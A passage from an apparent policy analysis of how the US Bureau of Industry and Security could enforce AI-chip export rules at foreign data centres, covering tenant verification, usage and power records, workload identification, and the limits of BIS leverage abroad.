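To enforce the rule, BIS would need to know who each large tenant really is, how many chips it can use and, because of the recommender exemption, what it runs on them. BIS would have to get most of this information from the data centres.

Checking who rents the chips is the most tractable part of the problem. BIS's January rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, already makes a buyer in China screen remote users as a condition of the licence. BIS could attach similar conditions to licences for Malaysia or Brazil, and require the operator to keep ownership records and report new tenants. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it doesn't appear to have finished that rule. Resellers make customers particularly hard to identify.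 If a Johor data centre rents to a Singapore broker, which rents to a Hangzhou company, the operator may know only the broker.

The operator's scheduling and billing records should show how many chips each account used and for how long. Investigators could compare these records with the building's electricity use and the number of chips Nvidia's customers shipped there. An operator that hid a Chinese customer renting 1,000 H100s would have to explain roughly a megawatt of power that no declared customer was using.

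Finding out what a tenant is running is much harder. Training a large language model keeps many chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them, but training a large recommender system can do the same. Monitoring internet traffic may not help either, because tenants can carry data on hard drives, as the engineers did. An inspector could ask to see the tenant's code, or the operator could log what kinds of program each cluster runs, but honest customers have good reasons to refuse both. A Malaysian bank, for example, may not want the operator reporting on its software to the US government.

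BIS also can't order a foreign company to hand over its records as it could an American one, and its officers usually need the host government's cooperation to visit. Its best leverage is that it can block new chip shipments to an operator that won't share its records. That leverage is strongest in the five countries where nearly every purchase by a local company now needs a licence. In Japan, where Datasection is based, an operator that didn't disclose its Chinese tenants might never have to apply for a licence.
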